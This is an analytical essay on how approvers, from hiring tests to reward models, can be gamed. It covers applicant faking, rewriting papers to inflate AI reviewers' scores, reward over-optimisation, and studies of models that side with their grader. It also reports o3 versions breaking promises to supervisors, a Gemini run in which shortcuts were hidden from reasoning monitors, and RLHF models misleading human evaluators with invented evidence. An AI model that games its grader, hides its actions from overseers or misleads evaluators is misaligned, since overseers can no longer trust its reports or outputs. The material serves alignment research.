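Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998), in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, gave a personality test to 197 applicants for jobs at a Colorado ski resort, such as housekeeper and front desk clerk. They gave the same test to 73 people already doing those jobs, and promised them that managers would not see individual answers. The test included a scale designed to detect deliberate exaggeration, and applicants averaged 1.09 standard deviations higher on it than employees. Of the applicants with complete data, 13% scored at least three standard deviations above the employees' average, which the researchers labelled extreme.

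They then ranked those 162 applicants by conscientiousness, the trait that most consistently predicts job performance, and counted how many extreme scorers an employer would hire by going down the list.

A weakness of this design is that a conscientious person might answer honestly and still score high on the exaggeration scale. Peterson, Griffith and Converse (2009), in *Examining the Role of Applicant Faking in Hiring Decisions*, instead compared two sets of answers from the same people. They told 370 students that a consulting firm was recruiting customer service staff, and had them fill in an application that included a conscientiousness test. They then revealed that there was no job and asked for honest answers to the same test. A student counted as a faker if the first score was more than 8.23 points higher than the second, on a scale from 12 to 60. Measurement error alone should produce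 a gap that large only about 2.5% of the time, but 19.5% of the students had one.

| Share hired | Extreme exaggerators (Rosse and colleagues) | Fakers (Peterson and colleagues) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 13% | 19.5% | 13% |
| Top 30% | 33% | 29.7% | 34% |
| Top 20% | 44% | 28.4% | 42% |
| Top 10% | 56% | 40.5% | 57% |
| Top 5% | 88% | not given | 70% |

The last column comes from a simple model in which honest scores follow a normal distribution and 13% of applicants inflate their scores by 1.5 standard deviations. The boost was chosen to fit the ski resort data, so the match doesn't prove that applicants behaved this way. The model does show why the share of fakers rises with the pass mark. If the pass mark is one standard deviation above the honest average, a faker is 4.4 times as likely to pass as an honest applicant. At two standard deviations, the ratio is 13.6. Each rise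 in the pass mark removes a larger proportion of honest applicants than of fakers, so fakers make up more of those who pass.

The top 5% at the ski resort was only eight people, seven of whom had extreme scores, so the difference between 88% and the model's 70% could easily be chance.

Peterson and colleagues also found that every faker in the top 10% would have missed that group on their honest score. Not all of them necessarily faked, because someone who rushed the second questionnaire and scored low would count as a faker, and choosing people by their first score favours anyone whose first score was higher than their second for whatever reason. Some changes were clearly not faking. For example, one student scored 38 points lower as an applicant than under the honest instructions. The winner's curse therefore probably explains part of the rise in the second column of results.

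*Do applicants fake?* also retested real applicants and found that a significant number had faked. Bing and Davison (2021) cite it for an estimate of up to 30% to 50%.

### Whether faking leads to worse hires

Faking does harm when some applicants do it more than others without being better at the job. Some psychologists argue that faking may be useful information, because an applicant who knows what an employer wants to hear understands social expectations. Rosse and colleagues respond by citing an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), in which the tendency to give socially desirable answers had a correlation of only 0.01 with job performance. They add that knowing what people want to hear could help someone who deals briefly with customers, but that an auditor should give correct answers rather than desired ones.

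Faking can harm hiring even when correcting for it barely changes the correlation between test scores and performance, which is the usual evidence that faking is harmless. The correlation describes all the applicants, but an employer hires from the top. In the model above, faking that is unrelated to quality reduces the correlation by 11% and the top 5%'s advantage over the average applicant by 22%. The people hired are still better than average, because faking adds only a fixed amount to an applicant's score.

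Studies of real outcomes mostly reach the same conclusion. *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures* followed 162 people who took a test when they applied for a job selling pharmaceuticals and again after they were hired. About half had faked on at least one trait, and the fakers performed worse. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, a meta-analysis by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, found that personality tests consistently predicted performance better when little depended on the result.

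Making a test harder to fake does not necessarily make it more accurate. *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary rating scales with a format that makes people choose between statements. According to the research organisation HumRRO, the second format was harder to fake but predicted no better. Huber and colleagues suggest that faked answers on the ordinary scales may still measure something useful, such as the applicant's idea of a good employee.

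Correcting the scores afterwards also has limits. When Rosse and colleagues subtracted each applicant's exaggeration score from their conscientiousness score, the number of extreme exaggerators in the top eight fell from seven to four, but the number in the top 16 fell only from nine to eight. Peterson and colleagues added a test of reasoning ability, which was unrelated to faking. Giving the two tests equal weight reduced the share of fakers in the top 10% from 40.5% to 27.0%. With 37 people hired, that difference could be due to chance.

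### What interviews predict

Interviews give applicants another chance to please, and how well they predict job performance depends on how the employer runs them. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer rates the answers on a fixed scale. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated that interview ratings correlate with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. If an employer hires the top 10%, the normal model predicts that the new staff will perform 0.74 standard deviations better than the average applicant with structured interviews and 0.33 better with unstructured ones.

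Older estimates were 0.51 and 0.38, but they included large corrections for range restriction, the effect that also makes grant scores look less accurate among funded projects. Sackett and colleagues argue that the corrections were too large, especially in studies of existing employees whose employer had not used the measure being studied to hire them. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that the range can be narrow in those studies too, so omitting the correction may make the estimates too low. The dispute affects the size of the estimates more than the advantage of structure.

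Neither side's figures measure how accurate a hiring method would remain if applicants learned to beat it. A study of existing employees is especially weak evidence of this, because they already have the job and so have less reason to try.

### When AI writes the application

An approver's exploitable error can grow even if the approver doesn't change. On Freelancer.com, people apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a proposal, much like a cover letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs between 2021 and 2024, using a language model to rate from 0 to 18 how closely proposals engaged with the details of the job.

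Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employers valued tailored proposals. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26, when the average price was $149. Among the workers hired, those whose proposals were one standard deviation more tailored were also about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

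Most proposals took less than two minutes to write, so the text itself was weak evidence of skill. Galdin and Silbert argue that proposals worked as a signal because they took effort, and that workers who put more effort into them were more likely to do the job well.

In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT, and those that workers spent longer on were less tailored than the tool's other proposals. For jobs posted from late March 2024, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result. The time a worker spent on a proposal still did, but employers cannot see it. Employers had partly adjusted, and now valued an increase of one standard deviation in tailoring at about $15, down from $26.

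To estimate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and removed the proposals from it. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The model infers ability from workers' prices and effort instead of measuring it, and the simulation removes the signal completely. Still, the predicted damage is moderate. An employer who stops trusting a signal that no longer works loses its information but can still use price and reputation.

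An approver that is itself an AI may be easier to exploit, because anyone can practise on the same model. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, took 60 papers submitted to the ICLR conference and had a language model rewrite each one with an AI-written review to hand. One rewrite cost about 25 cents. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewriting models ran no new experiments and mostly changed the style, adding cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Many of the more substantial edits were interpretations that the results did not support.

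Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers have varied weaknesses, which partly cancel out, while one rewriting strategy works on several AI models. In their data, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. The correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper was about 0.14, so AI reviewers agreed with humans about as much as humans agreed with each other.

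Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, question whether the rewriting was only cosmetic, since the instructions did not rule out deeper changes and may have encouraged them. They tested 984 papers from another field's reviewing system, editing each for up to ten rounds. The settings ranged from allowing only cosmetic edits to letting the editing model invent results, which could raise a score without improving the paper. In specific scenarios, the editing raised the scores of 36% of the papers. There is therefore good evidence that AI reviewers can be exploited, but the average gain from changes of style alone is uncertain.

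The weakest candidates may gain most. Rosse told the Los Angeles Times, in *Who's More Motivated to Fake It on a Personality Test*, that less-qualified applicants benefit most from faking because strong ones have little room to improve. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) likewise reports that rephrasing most easily inflated the scores of papers that an AI reviewer had first rated poorly. Some of that could be noise, because a paper with an unluckily low first score will tend to score higher the second time even if it is unchanged.

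### Yudkowsky's argument about predictable errors

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on human ratings is dangerous because raters' mistakes are regular. The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes his argument in full. An AI that predicts ratings as accurately as possible must also predict the mistakes. If it then seeks the highest rating, it will favour the cases that people misjudge. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* adds that this can happen without any ill will from the AI, because overestimates are most common among very high ratings.

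One participant in the dialogue asks why a slightly inaccurate model of human preferences should be catastrophic instead of slightly harmful. The second agrees that errors are harmless if they are small everywhere, but expects ratings to be wildly wrong in some situations. The first then suggests that a very large number of examples might capture every feature that matters. The second replies that after intensive training on ratings, an AI could understand what people want and still aim at the rating process instead.

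The hiring evidence supports the first part of Yudkowsky's argument. The ski resort applicants had no scoring key or feedback, yet they scored better than the employees on nearly every desirable trait. The exception was excitement-seeking, which an employer would probably not want. If people can guess an approver's preferences in one attempt, an AI that learns from many ratings should be able to learn them much more precisely.

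The hiring evidence is less helpful on whether the result is catastrophic. Faking made hires worse, but not worse than hiring at random, as we would expect if faking adds a limited amount to the score and the fakers are otherwise ordinary applicants. An AI's options are not limited in that way, and if it can propose actions far worse than anything the approver has seen, and one of them looks excellent, the loss can be much larger than from any bad hire. Whether the result is catastrophic therefore depends mainly on how wrong the ratings get in unfamiliar cases, and hiring provides few of those.

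### Turner's argument about motives

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objects to building an AI whose goal is to get high evaluations. Turner imagines a mother who can make her child care either about working hard or about her judging that he works hard. The child has a reason to look for ways to deceive her only if he cares about her judgment. Similarly, an AI that wants its plans to be rated highly will search for plans that fool the evaluator, however good the evaluator is. Turner applies this to approval-directed agents such as Christiano's Arthur, who takes whichever action Hugh would rate highest. The danger is small with a handful of possible actions, but if an action can be several paragraphs of text, Turner expects a capable agent to find some that mislead Hugh.

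Christiano replies that Hugh would not approve of a search for his own mistakes, but this helps only if Hugh can recognise such a search. Other readers objected that Turner's argument proves too much, because a marker who gives full marks to one exact plan and zero to everything else cannot be fooled. Turner accepts this but thinks such a marker works only when people already know the plan they want, in which case they hardly need the AI to find it.

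Turner also distinguishes an AI trained with ratings from one that wants ratings. Rewards shape how an AI behaves, but it may come to care about the work itself. Experiments can address the separate question of whether training on approval teaches models to mislead their evaluators.

Job applicants are a partial test of whether people who want a high score will do anything to get one, since nearly all applicants want a good evaluation. Most of the students and ski resort applicants did not exaggerate to an extreme degree. Honesty, fear of being caught and lack of interest in the job may all have held them back, and an AI might lack any of these. But the minority who did exaggerate had much more influence on the results because of selection. An approver who picks the best of many candidates can therefore have a serious problem even if few of them are trying to deceive.

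### How to test for exploitable error

Repeating a review measures noise, but finding exploitable error requires someone to try to exploit it. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to do this before they let an AI reviewer influence decisions. The studies of hiring suggest how:

- Choose candidates whose quality can be measured without the approver. For computer programs, this could mean a hidden set of tests. For research proposals, it could mean carrying out a sample of them.
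- Assign the candidates at random to two groups. Leave one group unchanged.
- Give the people or AI systems responsible for the other group a reward that depends only on the approval score. Tell them what is known about the approver, and let them see scores and try again.
- Have the approver score both groups again without knowing which is which.
- Measure quality in both groups before and after, using a method that does not share the approver's weaknesses.

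If score and quality are on the same scale, then

exploitable gain = (rise in score − rise in score of unchanged group) − (rise in quality − rise in quality of unchanged group)

Suppose the rewarded group's scores rise by 1.2 points and its quality by 0.3, while the unchanged group's scores rise by 0.1 and its quality stays the same. The exploitable gain is 1.2 minus 0.1 minus 0.3, or 0.8 points. The comparison with the unchanged group is needed because scores can rise by chance, especially if the test uses candidates that first scored badly. Quality has to be measured too, since some attempts to please an approver are real improvements, which is what Baumann's and Hatzel's groups disagree about.

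The test should give candidates a realistic reward for faking and realistic means of doing it. Peterson and colleagues had to invent a job because people who expect nothing from a test have little reason to fake it. For an AI approver, candidates should get at least as many attempts in the test as they will have when the approver is in use. A trick that only a few candidates can use may barely change the average gain but still decide who comes first, so the tester should also mix the altered candidates with unaltered ones and count how many of the altered ones reach the top 10%, the top 1% and whatever stricter cut-off the approver will apply.

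## What happens when AI is optimised against an automated approver

A job applicant usually gets one attempt at each employer. An AI in training gets a very large number of attempts against the same approver, and each success changes what it proposes next. The approver is normally a program. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used form of this training, called group relative policy optimisation:

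- The AI writes a group of answers to one request.
- An automated approver scores each answer. It may be a reward model, another language model, or a program that checks the result.
- The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
- It then adjusts the AI so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

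The division gives rare successes extra weight. If four of eight answers score 1 and the rest score 0, each successful answer has an adjusted score of 1. If only one succeeds, its adjusted score is 2.6. This helps the AI learn from its first correct solution to a hard problem, but the first answer that fools the approver gets the same extra weight.

### Which lessons carry over from human institutions

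The winner's curse applies to training too, and an automated approver's reliability also depends on the candidates it judges. Reviewers at ICLR agreed less as the differences between papers shrank. Similarly, a reward model that sorts an AI's early answers well may do worse once training has made all the answers look good.

Random scoring errors matter less in AI training than in grant funding. One lucky score can decide a grant, but training depends on how well each kind of answer scores on average. If random errors have a standard deviation of one point, their average over 1,000 similar answers is typically about 0.03 points from zero. A bias of 0.1 points towards confident answers remains 0.1 points however many answers are scored. Training therefore averages out much of the random error but is still shaped by errors that repeat. The studies of grants and conferences mostly measured random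 error, so they provide little evidence about the repeated errors that matter most here.

Hiring is a better guide, but a trick can spread further in training. About 13% of the ski resort's applicants exaggerated extremely. A stricter pass mark would raise their share among the people hired, but not among the next year's applicants. In training, answers that fooled the approver become more common in the next round. Training also samples more outputs, so rare tricks are more likely to turn up. Best-of-100 has a 1% chance of including an output that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. A training run with eight answers to each of 100,000 requests would include about 80 such outputs, even if training didn't make them more common.

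A trick can also spread without any change to the AI's parameters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that revised its own written instructions to satisfy an automated judge. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at finding defects did not change. Because the revised instructions applied to every later input, the trick affected all of them.

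*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models with reinforcement learning in four games with built-in loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### How quality rises and then falls

Developers often found that optimising too hard against a reward model made answers worse, an effect called over-optimisation. Measuring it with human raters would have been very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This reference model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised an AI against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the reference model.

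The smaller model's score kept rising. The reference model's score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues described its path using d, the square root of the AI's distance from its original behaviour:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. A larger α means faster improvement at first, and a larger β means an earlier decline. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the d at which it peaks.

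Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using results for up to 1,000 candidates. The curve still fit when they ran an experiment with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. An AI with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising distance during reinforcement learning didn't improve the quality achieved at any given distance, so the penalty worked much like stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

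Methods that train the AI directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

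These experiments probably understate the problem with real approval. In Gao and colleagues' design, the reference model provides both the training data and the final measure of quality, so the only measurable errors are the smaller model's failures to imitate it. If the reference model overrates confident answers, the resulting confidence counts as an improvement.

### Measuring how far optimisation has gone

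The distance in these formulas is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original AI. It compares how likely each answer is now with how likely it was before, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the AI's new answers. For best-of-N, it depends only on N:

- Rank the AI's possible answers by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Before selection, every position is equally likely.
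- An answer at position u wins only if the other N − 1 candidates rank below it. Selection therefore makes that position N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before.
- The average logarithm of this ratio is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). For the winner of N candidates, log u averages −1/N.

The result is

distance = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives a distance of 1.4 for ten candidates, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. If answers can repeat or tie, the true distance is smaller.

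Quality under best-of-N usually declines slowly after its peak because the distance grows so slowly with N. Suppose quality peaks at a distance of 4, or about 150 candidates. By Gao and colleagues' formula, the gain would not disappear until the distance reached 16, at about 24 million candidates. Reinforcement learning loses its gain much sooner. Without a penalty, its distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, the square root of the distance, grows in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

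However, distance is a poor way to compare the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more distance than best-of-N for the same improvement. Training can change an AI in ways that don't affect its score but still add to the distance.

A change that targets the approver's flaw can do much more damage than a less targeted change at the same distance. Suppose one answer in 10,000 fools the approver and scores five points more than the others, which all score almost the same. With λ at 2, the idealised formula for reinforcement learning raises the share of fooling answers to 69%, at a distance of 5.7. Best-of-N reaches that distance with about 820 candidates, but returns a fooling answer only 8% of the time. Most of its distance comes from choosing between ordinary answers whose scores barely differ, whereas almost all of the trained AI's distance comes from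 favouring answers that fool the approver.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They assume that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the AI moves a distance of at most K from its original behaviour, then

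gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, contain no information about any others. Nobody can therefore expect to do better than the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

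More data therefore raises the maximum gain very slowly. If every answer is relevant, the gain is at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, moving further from the original AI cannot help and may do harm. Together with a matching guarantee that Aouad and colleagues prove, the formula implies that a hundred times as much data justifies between 10 and 100 times as many candidates.

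Aouad and colleagues used a reference model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest quality each achieved with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) curve still explained about 95% after they added noise that reversed a third of the comparisons.

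This is good evidence that extra data has rapidly diminishing returns, but the exact formula is less certain. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model, and did very slightly better than √(log M) with noisy comparisons. Aouad and colleagues applied reinforcement learning's idealised formula to a fixed pool of 8,192 answers per request instead of running the training, so their results do not cover a trained AI that starts to produce answers outside the pool.

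### When best-of-N gets worse within realistic limits

Over-optimisation is not inevitable at the values of N that people use. Gui and colleagues, who proved the results on unequal and heavy-tailed errors described earlier, explain when it happens. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers at position u in the approver's ranking. The winner's expected quality is the average of Q(u), weighted by N × u^(N−1).

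As N grows, this average depends increasingly on the top of the ranking. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of possible answers 47% of the time. Best-of-N can get worse as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning some higher-ranked answers are worse on average than slightly lower-ranked ones. Gui and colleagues call the match between top scores and true quality tail calibration. Their test subtracts the average quality of all answers from the average quality of the top slice of the ranking. A negative result means picking from the top slice is worse than picking at random.

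| Experiment | Largest N | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, general requests | 60,000 | Quality rises, then falls |
| Gui and colleagues, mathematics, 8 combinations of reward model and problem set | 256 | No clear decline |
| Gui and colleagues, 65 combinations of reward model and task | 32 | Clear harm in 4, all involving code |

With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, one of the four harmful cases, the share of correct programs peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. The other three cases were harmful from the start, as described earlier.

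The mathematics results in the table come from reward models that saw both the question and the answer. When Gui and colleagues showed a reward model called Tulu only the answers, accuracy peaked with four candidates and was 6 points lower with 256. The missing question may not be the cause, because when they masked the question but kept the usual format, the decline was small enough to be chance. The reward model was the same throughout, so changing how the answers are presented to it can greatly reduce the number of candidates a developer can safely use.

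Gui and colleagues also tested limiting N as a remedy wherever the top scores looked unreliable. They chose the limit using half of each dataset and measured its effect on the other half. In the six combinations with a negative tail result, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points over always using 32 candidates. Across all 65, the average gain was only 0.85 points, because most needed no limit. Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the risky cases almost as well as the tail test, so a developer who has only that measure can still use it as a warning.

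If an AI has trained against a reward model since the developer checked that model's scores, it needs a new test, because its answers no longer come from the distribution the developer checked.

### How training spreads habits that nobody rewarded

Training can also make a habit more common when the habit itself earns nothing. Biologists know this effect from evolution. Among widowbirds, a long tail can spread because it occurs together with other traits that help the bird survive, even though the tail itself does not help. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that a similar rule holds for one step of AI training:

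change in a trait's average = covariance between the trait and the reinforcement

An output's reinforcement is the factor by which a training step multiplies its probability. Suppose half of an AI's answers sound confident. If training makes those answers 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 55%. The formula gives the same result whether the approver rewards confidence itself or confident answers are just correct more often. The formula is closely related to the breeder's equation behind the normal model, except that training repeats the step many times and the covariance can change as the AI changes.

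Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the approver checks and then providing it.

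Suppose training can reinforce 1,000 successes. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there could receive all 1,000 reinforcements. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them receives at most ten, while a strategy that works everywhere can still receive 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also suggests that training may favour widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more situations.

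The argument is incomplete because variety alone gives an AI no reason to prefer the approver's judgment to the user's. Doing what the user asked also works in many environments. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where those judgments differ, so the danger depends on how often approvers make mistakes that an AI can predict.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that follows its grader and one that follows its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. Their method has four steps:

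- Write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer the opposite style.
- Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
- Train one copy of the model on each set.
- Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare the styles they use.

If both copies follow whatever their documents say the grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers put these beliefs into training documents because models sometimes treated a preference stated in the request as a test. The documents also gave users the opposite preference, because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users shared it. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party.

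They then tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed little during training, so later versions were probably not just better at absorbing whatever the documents contained. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

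A further test involved honesty. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test with an obvious grader could have made it look like an improvement. The 87% was close to the later version's rate before it saw any documents, which suggests it already usually broke the promise.

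Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Learning one way to exploit an approver may therefore make a model more responsive to approvers in general.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in ability and training, and Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 without the safety training that a released model would receive. Their work shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not how often it does.

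If reward-seeking develops, more training of the same kind may not remove it. A model that predicts its grader correctly gets a high score, so training does not penalise it. Penalties for particular bad actions may only teach the model which actions the grader detects.

### Penalising only what the approver can see

Google reported an example of that last problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to this reasoning by accident. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

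This is what selection on visible behaviour should produce. The approver could penalise a shortcut only if the model mentioned it, so a model could avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. The idealised formula for reinforcement learning shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that, before training, 60% of attempts are honest, 30% use a shortcut openly and 10% use one silently. Honest attempts score 0, silent shortcuts score 1 because they pass more tests, and open shortcuts score −1 after the penalty. With λ at 1, training has the following effect:

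| Kind of attempt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 61% |
| Open shortcut | 30% | 11% |
| Silent shortcut | 10% | 28% |

Someone monitoring the written reasoning would see shortcuts fall by more than 60%, although the true total falls only from 40% to 39%. The reasoning also becomes much less useful as evidence, because it reveals three-quarters of the shortcuts before training and less than a third afterwards. The table's figures are only an illustration, and Google's model may also have changed for other reasons. But in the example, silent shortcuts become more common because they score better than open ones, without any intention to deceive.

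Google cited the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can still read the reasoning to find shortcuts, as long as the training score does not depend on it. The developer can then fix the task that allowed the shortcut, or penalise shortcuts using evidence the model cannot change by leaving something out, such as a record of the files it opened.

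## What happens to human evaluators when AI is trained on approval

People can often spot a bad answer that a reward model scores highly. Over-optimisation does more harm if the resulting answers also fool people, because then nobody catches the mistakes. This could happen because reward models learn from human judgments and may pick up the weaknesses in those judgments.

### An experiment with readers and programmers

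*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, an AI chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the programming task, the AI wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test. There were 34 tests per program on average.

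The researchers used three automated approvers for training:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AIs.
- For programming, the approver accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with 2.4 simple tests on average. This approver's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people.

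The researchers then sampled 250 questions for each task and hired people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 programming students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

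| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The AI's correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, readers ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

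The table also reveals where the extra approvals went. A wrong verdict either approves a wrong output or rejects a correct one. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, then

rise in approval = extra wrong outputs approved + extra correct outputs approved

rise in wrong verdicts = extra wrong outputs approved − extra correct outputs approved

Half the sum of the two lines is the increase in approvals of wrong outputs. For programming, this is half the sum of 14.3 and 14.4, or about 14.3 points, so wrong programs account for the whole rise in approval. With the general reward, wrong answers account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approvals of correct answers fell by 4.8.

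The students spent slightly longer on programs written after training, 558 seconds compared with 540, so carelessness does not explain the extra mistakes. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators got worse, depending on the setting, which is too many to blame on a few gullible people.

The trained AI's wrong answers had fewer obvious flaws. Both versions of the AI invented evidence in the reading task, but the trained version's invented evidence looked more relevant, and its arguments were less likely to contradict themselves. Its wrong programs were more tangled, so students relied on tests instead of following the logic, and some of these programs passed every test a student wrote. In one example, students easily found the error in a clearly written program that passed 58.3% of the official tests, but were misled by the trained AI's program, which passed only 26.8%.

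For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the AI on correctness itself and had people judge its outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the AI misled people far less often when it was wrong, but approval rose only slightly or fell. A developer who compared the trained AIs by approval alone would therefore have preferred one that was wrong more often.

### A failed replication

Wen and colleagues present their result as an unintended effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the training was far from ordinary. They found two serious problems with the reading task:

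- The reward models never received the passage. They scored an argument using only the question and the two possible answers, so they could not check it.
- The AI itself saw only the beginning of most passages during training, because the code cut them to about 480 tokens. When the researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86–88% of examples no longer contained the information needed to answer.

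An AI that cannot find the right answer can still learn to sound right, and a reward model without access to the passage cannot distinguish answers that are right from those that only sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the AI came to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

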